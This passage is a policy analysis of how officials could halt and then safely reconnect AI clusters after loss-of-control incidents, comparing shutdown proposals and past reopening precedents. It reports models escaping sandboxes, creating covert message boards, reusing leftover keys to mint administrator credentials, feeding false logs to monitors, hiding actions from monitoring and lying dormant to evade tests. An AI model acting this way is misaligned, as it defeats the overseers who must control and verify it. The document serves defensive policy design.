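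California's test for starting a halt can also serve to end it because an imminent threat, unlike the federal trigger, can cease to exist. Read literally, though, the test could end the halt too early. A model that is switched off poses no imminent danger, so officials would have to withdraw the order as soon as the shutdown had worked, and the developer could then restart the model without fixing its fault. The test makes sense only if officials consider how dangerous the model would be if it ran again.

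The requirement to use the least restrictive measure could lead to a phased reopening if it applied throughout the halt. Suppose a model had attacked outside computers, and its developer then moved it to machines with no internet connection. If that removed the threat, the state could no longer justify a full shutdown, but it could still require the model to stay disconnected from the internet.

### Who would show that the danger has passed

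Neither the governor's announcement nor the press coverage identifies who would have to prove that the danger was over. The developer has the model, the records and the engineers, so it is best placed to produce the evidence. But if the state had to act because the developer refused to, officials would have good reason to distrust the developer's evidence. If the state instead had to prove that the danger remained, a developer could end the halt by withholding the information officials needed to prolong it.

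In court, the burden of proof would probably fall on the developer at first, because a company that asks for a temporary injunction normally has to show that it is likely to win. That test applies to suspending the order while the case continues. It does not determine who must prove what after a repair.

Independent verification organisations could provide more reliable evidence. The report recommends that the state license them to test models throughout training and use, and that they give regulators their unredacted findings. An organisation already familiar with a model could examine a repair faster than officials new to it. But Rif Saurous, of the evaluator METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reported. The report therefore suggests that officials consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies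 choose them.

If the law required a verifier's certificate before a restart, no halt could end until the state had licensed a verifier able to examine the model. A delay in licensing would prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to the model. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, creates a framework for verifiers, and he has ordered agencies to speed up their work on it. Lawmakers who want to require a certificate would need to name a substitute, such as a government laboratory, until verifiers are ready.

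The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and update the state's safety guidance. According to UA.News, the investigation is meant to identify lessons, but its account mentions no requirement to finish the investigation before officials rescind the order. Without that requirement, a harmless model need not stay shut down while investigators write a report. But an early finding on the cause would be some of the best evidence on whether to restart the model, so investigators should at least make that finding before officials lift the order.

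| | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | State officials |
| End condition | None | Imminent danger has passed |
| Who must prove it | Not specified; in practice, the company | Not specified in the public accounts |
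| Default if nobody acts | The halt continues | Probably the same, as the accounts mention no expiry date |
| Review | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Court challenge, with a possible temporary injunction |
| Status | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Not binding; needs legislation |

The two proposals also differ in how much harm would trigger a shutdown. California law already defines a catastrophic risk as an event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage, according to CalMatters. If a California shutdown law used that definition, its thresholds would be about five times the federal bill's for deaths and ten times for damage. But California could act before the harm occurred, while the federal bill's death and damage triggers apply only afterward.

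### Prospects in Congress and Sacramento

H.R. 9917 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress and that Moran will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety. It also describes plans to rework another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state AI laws less strict than the Act. California might then be able to keep a shutdown law of its own.

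California's legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reported. The drafters could still decide who must prove that the danger has passed.

### Carrying out the order, and undoing it

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. They studied the last resort, cutting a data centre's electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. Even if officials did cut the supply, backup generators or batteries might keep the machines running, as on-site power did in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection.

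The paper lists the possible responses in escalating steps, from monitoring to a power cut. The table shows the steps after monitoring. Whoever carries out a step would generally also have to reverse it.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the network or cancel credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
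| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre operator | Officials miss one of many connections |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The criticism applies only partly to the AI Kill Switch Act, since the bill would require companies to maintain a way to shut down a model and officials to check that they had used it. It applies much more strongly to systems that the developer no longer controls. In one scenario in the paper, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The model breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates new credentials for itself. The firm would probably earn too little for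 the bill to cover it, and the original developer would have no way to stop the model.

Lifting an order would be simple if the developer alone had acted. It would be harder after a forced network disconnection, because a single carrier that reconnected too soon could put the system back online. Reconnecting late would only delay that carrier's customers. Officials would need to know every company that had cut a connection and tell each one when to restore it.

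In the same scenario, the model gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Similar logs could persuade officials to lift an order too early. Colgan and colleagues also warn that a capable system might deceive, persuade or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. The people who decide on a restart would face the same pressure.

Some agents might copy themselves to other machines faster than officials could find them and issue an order. The paper acknowledges that a shutdown is unlikely to work against these agents. Keeping the original data centre closed would then do little to contain the agent, while the centre's other customers would remain without service.

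## A procedure for reconnecting networks and compute after an AI incident

The two American shutdown proposals leave open who must show that a halted AI system is safe to run again. Rules for ending earlier halts differ on this point, and the table compares them on the six parts of a reopening rule.

| Case | Restart condition | Phasing | Burden of proof | Standard of proof | Decision-maker and default | Re-closure trigger |
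|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | Security measures in place | By airport, then by type of user | Airports; for private flying, the FAA | Airport's own report | Secretary of Transportation; halt continues | None at first |
| European ash, 2010 | Ash under 2 mg per cubic metre | By ash concentration | Engine makers, later airlines | Makers' agreement, later a safety case | National authorities; halt continues | Ash above the limit |
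| US stock auctions | Price inside the collar, all market orders filled | Collar widens at each extension | Nobody; a formula decides | The formula | Exchange's computers; pause continues | Price stuck at its band for 15 seconds |
| New York markets, 2001 | Enough firms connected | Bonds before stocks | Exchanges and trading firms | Weekend test | Exchanges and firms; halt continues | None for failed connections |
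| London nickel, 2022 | Price limits and an analysis of positions | Daily limit widened | LME | LME's own declaration | LME; halt continues | None |
| WHO emergencies | Event no longer meets the definition | None | In practice, those who want to end it | None set | Director-General; alert continues, advice lapses | None |
| Ebola outbreaks | 42 days without a case | 90 days of extra surveillance | Health authorities | A count of days | Governments and WHO; outbreak stays open | A new case |
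| SolarWinds, 2020 | Rebuild and new passwords | By how far the intruder got | Each agency | Forensic analysis | CISA; halt continues | None |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Set by each customer | Pharmacies first | The company | Varied by customer | Each customer; link stays cut | None |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Repairs made, training offline | Offline first | OpenAI | Its own tests | OpenAI; halt continues | Critical alert not disproved in 30 minutes |
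| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | None | None required | In practice, the company | None | Secretary of Homeland Security; halt continues | None |

Nearly all of these halts continued unless someone decided to end them, but only the ash limits, the stock auctions, the Ebola rule and OpenAI's 30-minute rule set conditions in advance for halting again after reopening.

No published proposal covers all six parts for an AI incident. The two closest are a framework for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system and financial-sector guidance on reconnecting a hacked firm. The procedure below combines them with inferences from the cases. Recommendations without a named source are inferences that nobody has tested.

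### Conditions for a restart

Restart conditions differed across the cases because volcanic ash and Ebola outbreaks can subside while officials wait, but malicious code does not go away on its own. An AI incident resembles an intrusion, except that the operator usually wants to keep using the AI system that caused it.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which stops an incident by cutting off the system's computers, networks or power, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. He argues that responders must neutralise the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise the danger may return at nearly its old level. But he leaves the question of how to verify this outside his framework. Five conditions could fill the gap:

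1. The operator knows how the incident happened, including what led the model to act as it did.
2. Engineers have rebuilt the affected machines from software they trust.
3. The operator has replaced every password and key that the model could have copied.
4. Investigators have searched for copies of the model outside the places where it was supposed to run.
5. Outsiders have tested the monitoring and the shutdown switch.

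OpenAI's failed restart in July 2026 shows why an explanation of the cause has to include the model's behaviour. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI writes that responders investigated suspicious network scans on 27 June and traced them to an evaluation in which agents were using a software package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The day after evaluations resumed on the rebuilt service, agents made a new message board by writing messages into folder names. Their model had been through training while the first board existed, so rebuilding the service may not have removed the habit.

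Engineers may never fully explain why a model acted as it did, so the operator should be able to reopen the cluster without it. Deciding separately when to restore the machines and the model lets other work resume while researchers study the cause. After the July breach, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven most of the activity.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice*, agreed by finance ministries and central banks, sets a reasonable goal for the rebuild. A hacked organisation should restore its systems to "a known and trusted state" and show evidence of their integrity. An AI cluster has more to restore than an office network, because its operator also needs trusted copies of the training code, the scoring software and the model weights, all of which an agent might have altered. Engineers should copy the evidence of the incident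 before they wipe anything.

A rebuilt system is still exposed if its old keys work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential, so it did not have to repeat the original break-in. An operator should therefore first replace the keys that can create other credentials, and then cancel every account created with the old keys.

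The hardest condition to check is that no stray copies of the model remain. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical agent that splits its weights among thousands of home devices and leaves behind a small program, which monitors the news and reassembles the model when officials begin to relax containment. No reconnection rule could require investigators to search every device in the world, but they can examine the cluster and its outgoing traffic.

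For the cluster, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a memory test. A verifier uploads enough data to fill the cluster's memory and checks that the cluster can return it. If the memory holds 100 terabytes and the cluster correctly returns 99.5 terabytes of random data, which cannot be compressed, a model that needs one terabyte cannot fit in the remaining 0.5 terabytes. The test covers only memory that the verifier knows about, so investigators must also check the disks. They must disconnect the cluster from other storage too, or it could keep the test data elsewhere and fetch it when asked.

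Traffic records can narrow the search for copies of the model outside the cluster. If the outgoing links carried only 50 gigabytes after the model first ran, a full one-terabyte copy almost certainly did not leave that way. This works only if the records come from equipment the model could not alter. Otherwise, investigators should assume a copy may have left and look for it on rented machines and in every account the model is known to have used.

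The monitoring needs a live test because it can detect an escape even when the automatic shutdown fails. OpenAI's monitors caught the September escape quickly, but the automatic shutdown did not work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research also found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Before a restart, outside testers should stage an escape in the rebuilt cluster and measure the time from the escape until the machines stop.

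### Who proves it, and how strongly

In most of the cases, the people who wanted to reopen produced the evidence for it, and that arrangement suits AI incidents too. The cases differ more in whether anyone else checked that evidence. Airports in 2001 and OpenAI in 2026 certified themselves, while agencies had to consult CISA before rebuilding the networks worst affected by the SolarWinds compromise.

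The G7 group recommends that a hacked organisation hire an independent security firm and that the person responsible for its security sign an attestation. The attestation should set out the root cause, the evidence that the threat is gone, and the test results. Each client then decides whether to reconnect. SIFMA and FSSCC's *Reconnection Framework* (2025) notes that a firm may have to reassure dozens of business partners.

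This arrangement needs two changes for a cluster that ran a dangerous model. Officials should choose the checker instead of the operator, who can pick a lenient one. A client's consent should not be enough to reconnect the cluster, because a mistake could harm people who are not its clients.

The checker must also know what the cluster is running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records traffic through network taps, so that an operator could prove to an outside verifier that the cluster had run only declared work. The design is schematic. It would help the checker determine whether anything undeclared was running during the tests, but it does not address whether the declared work is safe.

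The standard of proof should depend on the damage a mistaken restart could do. A cluster that ran the model has enough chips to run many copies of it, so its operator should meet all five conditions. The checker should also repeat the most important tests instead of reading the operator's results.

A hospital or payment network that lost its connections only because it was linked to the cluster should face a lighter test. Its operator should rebuild any machine that exchanged data with the cluster, replace the credentials they shared, and keep the link to the cluster closed. A signed statement and a spot check within a day would be enough. The test should depend on what the network contains rather than who owns it, so a hospital with enough chips to run the model should meet the stricter standard for those machines.

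Physical limits on what a model can reach should count for more than good behaviour in tests. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that models may behave differently in tests.

### Opening in steps

The authorities in the earlier cases chose the order of reopening for different reasons. The FAA began with the flights it could check most easily, and UnitedHealth with the service patients could least do without. After an AI incident, need should determine the order among the bystanders, and danger the order within the cluster:

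1. Essential services, such as pharmacies and emergency payments, return over a few monitored connections.
2. The bystander networks regain their other connections, except those to the cluster.
3. The cluster starts up with no outside connections, and outsiders test it.
4. The cluster may exchange data with a short list of approved destinations.
5. The cluster regains wider outgoing access, if it needs any.

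Outgoing connections come last because a model needs them to attack other computers or to copy itself. OpenAI's decision in October to train without the live internet suggests that many clusters can do useful work for a long time before that step.

The third step resembles the "safe mode" in which Gruetzemacher recommends diagnosing systems until responders have verified that the threat is gone. This step is safer than running a connected cluster, but it still carries risk. During the September pause, OpenAI's test agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Removing the cables is therefore better than blocking traffic with software.

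Reconnection can be partial. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) lists partial measures, such as pausing traffic in one direction or suspending one organisation's access to a shared service. It recommends starting with low-value test transactions between selected partners, first in a test system and then in the live one outside working hours.

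After each interval without problems, officials could widen the limits by one step, for example from ten approved destinations to a hundred. In US stock auctions, the price limits widen with time alone. A cluster's limits should widen only if the operator has also passed a new test during the interval, because an AI system that causes no problems may only be waiting for looser limits.

The annex also advises partners to agree beforehand how far to roll back if a reconnection fails. They could move the cluster back one step if they find an unexplained credential, but should disconnect it completely if they find an unauthorised outside connection. Gruetzemacher adds that the system should disconnect by default if the shutdown mechanism is compromised.

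### If nobody decides

An order that expires automatically won't stay in force just because officials forget about it or avoid a hard decision. The flight ban near American nuclear sites lapsed after a week, while the open-ended flight restrictions around Washington became permanent. But automatic expiry can also lift a restriction that is still needed. WHO was often days late in replacing its expired advice, and a similar delay in renewing an isolation order could let a contaminated cluster back online.

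For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that can be reset quickly. When a system is working to undermine human control, he wants each measure to stay in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

The halt on the cluster that ran the model should continue until someone decides to end it. To prevent neglect, officials should answer a complete application to reconnect it within seven days and give reasons if they refuse. If they miss the deadline, the application should go to a court or an independent panel, and the cluster should stay isolated in the meantime.

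For bystander networks, the order should lapse after five days unless officials renew it separately for each network and explain why. A reminder a day before the deadline would reduce the chance of an accidental lapse. The order could last 14 days for other clusters that shared customers or software with the suspect one, because they could run a copy of the model, although there is no evidence that they did. In every case, a lapse would remove only the legal order, so a hospital's partners could still refuse to reconnect.

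### When one country reconnects and another refuses

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the lack of international coordination is one of his framework's most significant limitations. None of the earlier cases solves this problem either. For example, the African Union kept its mpox alert after WHO ended the global one.

A country that refuses to reconnect can block its direct links to the reopened cluster, but traffic can still arrive through a third country. It can also block the cluster's known addresses, but a model that has rented machines elsewhere would not use those addresses. Refusing therefore protects the country only partly, and the country loses any services that depend on the cluster.

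The risk also grows with the number of countries deciding separately, because one country that reopens too early could expose all the others. If five countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of reopening a contaminated cluster, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent.

Governments should agree before an incident on whose checks they will accept. A country that wanted to reconnect would share the checker's evidence, and a country that refused would name the condition it considered unmet and review its refusal every month. Both would keep medical and emergency payment traffic flowing. Without such an agreement, each country will decide for itself, and a government that distrusts its rival will probably refuse to reconnect, regardless of the evidence.

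Checking a rival's claims is difficult even with an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of identifying AI training by the number of chips in use as low, because a country could split one large job into several that look innocent. To detect this, the country doing the checking would need access to the cluster's network traffic, which the rival's government may not allow if the cluster also does military work.

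### A worked example

Suppose a model attacks outside computers from a training cluster, and officials isolate the cluster on day 0. Three networks linked to the cluster also go offline. They belong to a hospital group, a payment processor and a logistics company. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Rebuild finished | Cost of another day's wait (c) | Loss if a hidden copy remains (L) | Chance of a hidden copy after the rebuild |
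|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnect hospitals | Day 3 | $6 million | $400 million | 5% |
| Reconnect payments | Day 4 | $8 million | $800 million | 5% |
| Reconnect logistics company | Day 6 | $1 million | $200 million | 5% |
| Let cluster use approved connections | Day 14 | $3 million | $5 billion | 10% |
| Let cluster use the open internet | Day 14 | $0.5 million | A further $20 billion | 10% |

The losses for the cluster are much larger because it could run many copies of the model. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and these losses would meet that definition. Each day of delay before the last step costs little because the cluster can already do most of its work.

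After each rebuild, outside testers carry out one round of tests a day. Each round has a 50 per cent chance (d) of finding a hidden copy if one exists. If they find one, engineers rebuild again, and L is the loss over and above the cost of that second rebuild. Reopening depends on a clean result, so the waiting-cost inequality becomes

p × d × L > c,

where p is the current chance that a copy remains. Another round is worthwhile while this holds, and the silence formula gives the new value of p after each clean round.

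For the payment processor, the first round is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $800 million = $20 million, more than the $8 million cost of another day. If that round is clean, p falls to 0.025 / 0.975, or 2.6 per cent. The second round is then worth about $10 million, and a clean result lowers p to 1.3 per cent. A third round would be worth only $5 million, so the processor reconnects after two clean rounds, on day 6.

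The next table gives the results for every step, first with the original detection rate and then with half of it.

| Step | Rounds and date, d = 50% | Remaining chance | Rounds and date, d = 25% | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1, day 4 | 2.6% | 0, day 3 | 5% |
| Payments | 2, day 6 | 1.3% | 1, day 5 | 3.8% |
| Logistics company | 3, day 9 | 0.7% | 4, day 10 | 1.6% |
| Cluster, approved connections | 7, day 21 | 0.09% | 14, day 28 | 0.2% |
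| Cluster, open internet | 12, day 26 | 0.003% | 25, day 39 | 0.008% |

Halving the detection rate delays the cluster's return to approved connections by one week and to the open internet by 13 days. But the hospitals and the payment processor reconnect a day earlier, because another day of a weaker test is too unlikely to find anything to justify staying closed. They are no safer, and the chance that a copy remains in the hospitals is almost twice as high.

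A better response to a weak test is to reduce L, the loss that a hidden copy could cause. If reconnecting only the hospitals' pharmacy and patient-record systems lowers L from $400 million to $100 million, the expected loss from reopening on day 3 falls from $20 million to $5 million.

Officials could roughly measure the detection rate, d, by hiding harmless dummy copies in the cluster before the tests, without telling the testers where they are. If the testers find 10 of 20, the best estimate of d is 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 27 to 73 per cent. The true rate may be lower, because a capable model might hide a copy better than the officials hid theirs. The chance that a copy exists at all is much harder to estimate, and the checker should recalculate the dates with pessimistic values.

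### Silence from a system that can wait

The very small chances in the last two rows of the table are not credible, because they depend on every hidden copy being equally exposed to every round of tests. An AI system may be able to stay inactive until the tests are over, so finding no sign of it is weaker evidence that it is gone than the same result would be for a disease.

Suppose that one in five hidden copies would escape every round. After seven clean rounds, the chance that a copy remains in the cluster is

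(0.02 + 0.08 × 0.5^7) / (0.02 + 0.08 × 0.5^7 + 0.9) = 2.2 per cent,

not 0.09 per cent. The expected loss from allowing approved connections is then about $112 million instead of $4 million, and more rounds would hardly reduce it.

A deeper rebuild would help much more. If replacing the disks and low-level software lowered the initial chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, seven clean rounds would leave a chance of about 0.2 per cent and an expected loss of about $10 million. This would be worth doing even if it cost $20 million and added ten days at $3 million a day. On a larger scale, Gruetzemacher similarly writes that replacing network and computing infrastructure would give almost complete confidence, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do it except after a near-existential disaster.

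Testers can also try to provoke a hidden copy of the model into acting. They could connect the isolated cluster to a simulated internet containing false reports that the restrictions had ended, and leave passwords that appear to work where an agent would find them. Any response would be strong evidence of a copy, but a lack of response would be only weak evidence that none exists, since a capable model might recognise the simulation. Rebuilding and physical isolation do not depend on the model's behaviour, so they should provide most of the evidence that no copy remains.

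### Objections to a strict rule

**A strict reopening rule discourages people from halting.** An engineer who knows that stopping a run could lead to three weeks of inspections has a reason to dismiss an ambiguous alarm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) also discuss disincentives in their proposed process for correcting or withdrawing released models. RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and without them an alarm is easier to dismiss.

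A long closure could deter an operator from halting at all. Suppose, in the example, that an alarm has a 10 per cent chance of being real and that the operator would bear $500 million of the $5 billion loss. Ignoring the alarm would cost the operator an expected $50 million, while a 21-day closure would cost it $63 million, so it would ignore the alarm. If it could resume after a two-day check, halting would cost only $6 million, and it would stop the run.

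The rule should therefore treat a prompt voluntary halt more leniently. If the model stayed inside its barrier, the developer should be able to restart it without outside approval after recording the cause and testing the shutdown switch. The full procedure would apply if the model got out or if officials had to order the halt. Developers would then have a reason to claim that the barrier had held when it hadn't, so outsiders should inspect a random sample of these halts. Some disincentive to halt would remain, because an honest developer can't know at the start which procedure will apply.

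**The checkers may not get enough access.** METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their findings. How much access checkers get depends partly on what companies choose to give. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That was a planned exercise, and a company may be less open in an emergency, when it fears lawsuits.

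A rule can keep an operator closed until it gives inspectors access, but it won't increase the number of qualified inspectors. If none is available within a week, a government laboratory should carry out a shorter check, and the cluster should reopen under tighter limits. This would be a weaker safeguard than a full inspection, but a shortage of inspectors should not keep an operator closed indefinitely.

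**Bystanders bear much of the cost of waiting.** At the original detection rate, the closures in the example cost $146.5 million. The hospitals, the payment processor and the logistics company bear $81 million (55 per cent) of this, although none of them ran the model. The objection is largely correct. Reopening bystanders first shortens their closure, but they still lose money, and money cannot compensate a patient who dies because a hospital was offline.

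The cluster's operator should pay the bystanders' losses even if no one finds a hidden copy. English food law compensates a closed business only if officials had no good reason to close it, but that business was the suspected source of the danger, unlike the bystanders here. A small operator might go bankrupt before it could pay, so the law would also have to require insurance. The G7 group notes that workable contingency arrangements reduce the pressure to reconnect hastily. A hospital that cannot run on paper for a week, for example, will need its connections back before anyone can be confident that they are safe.
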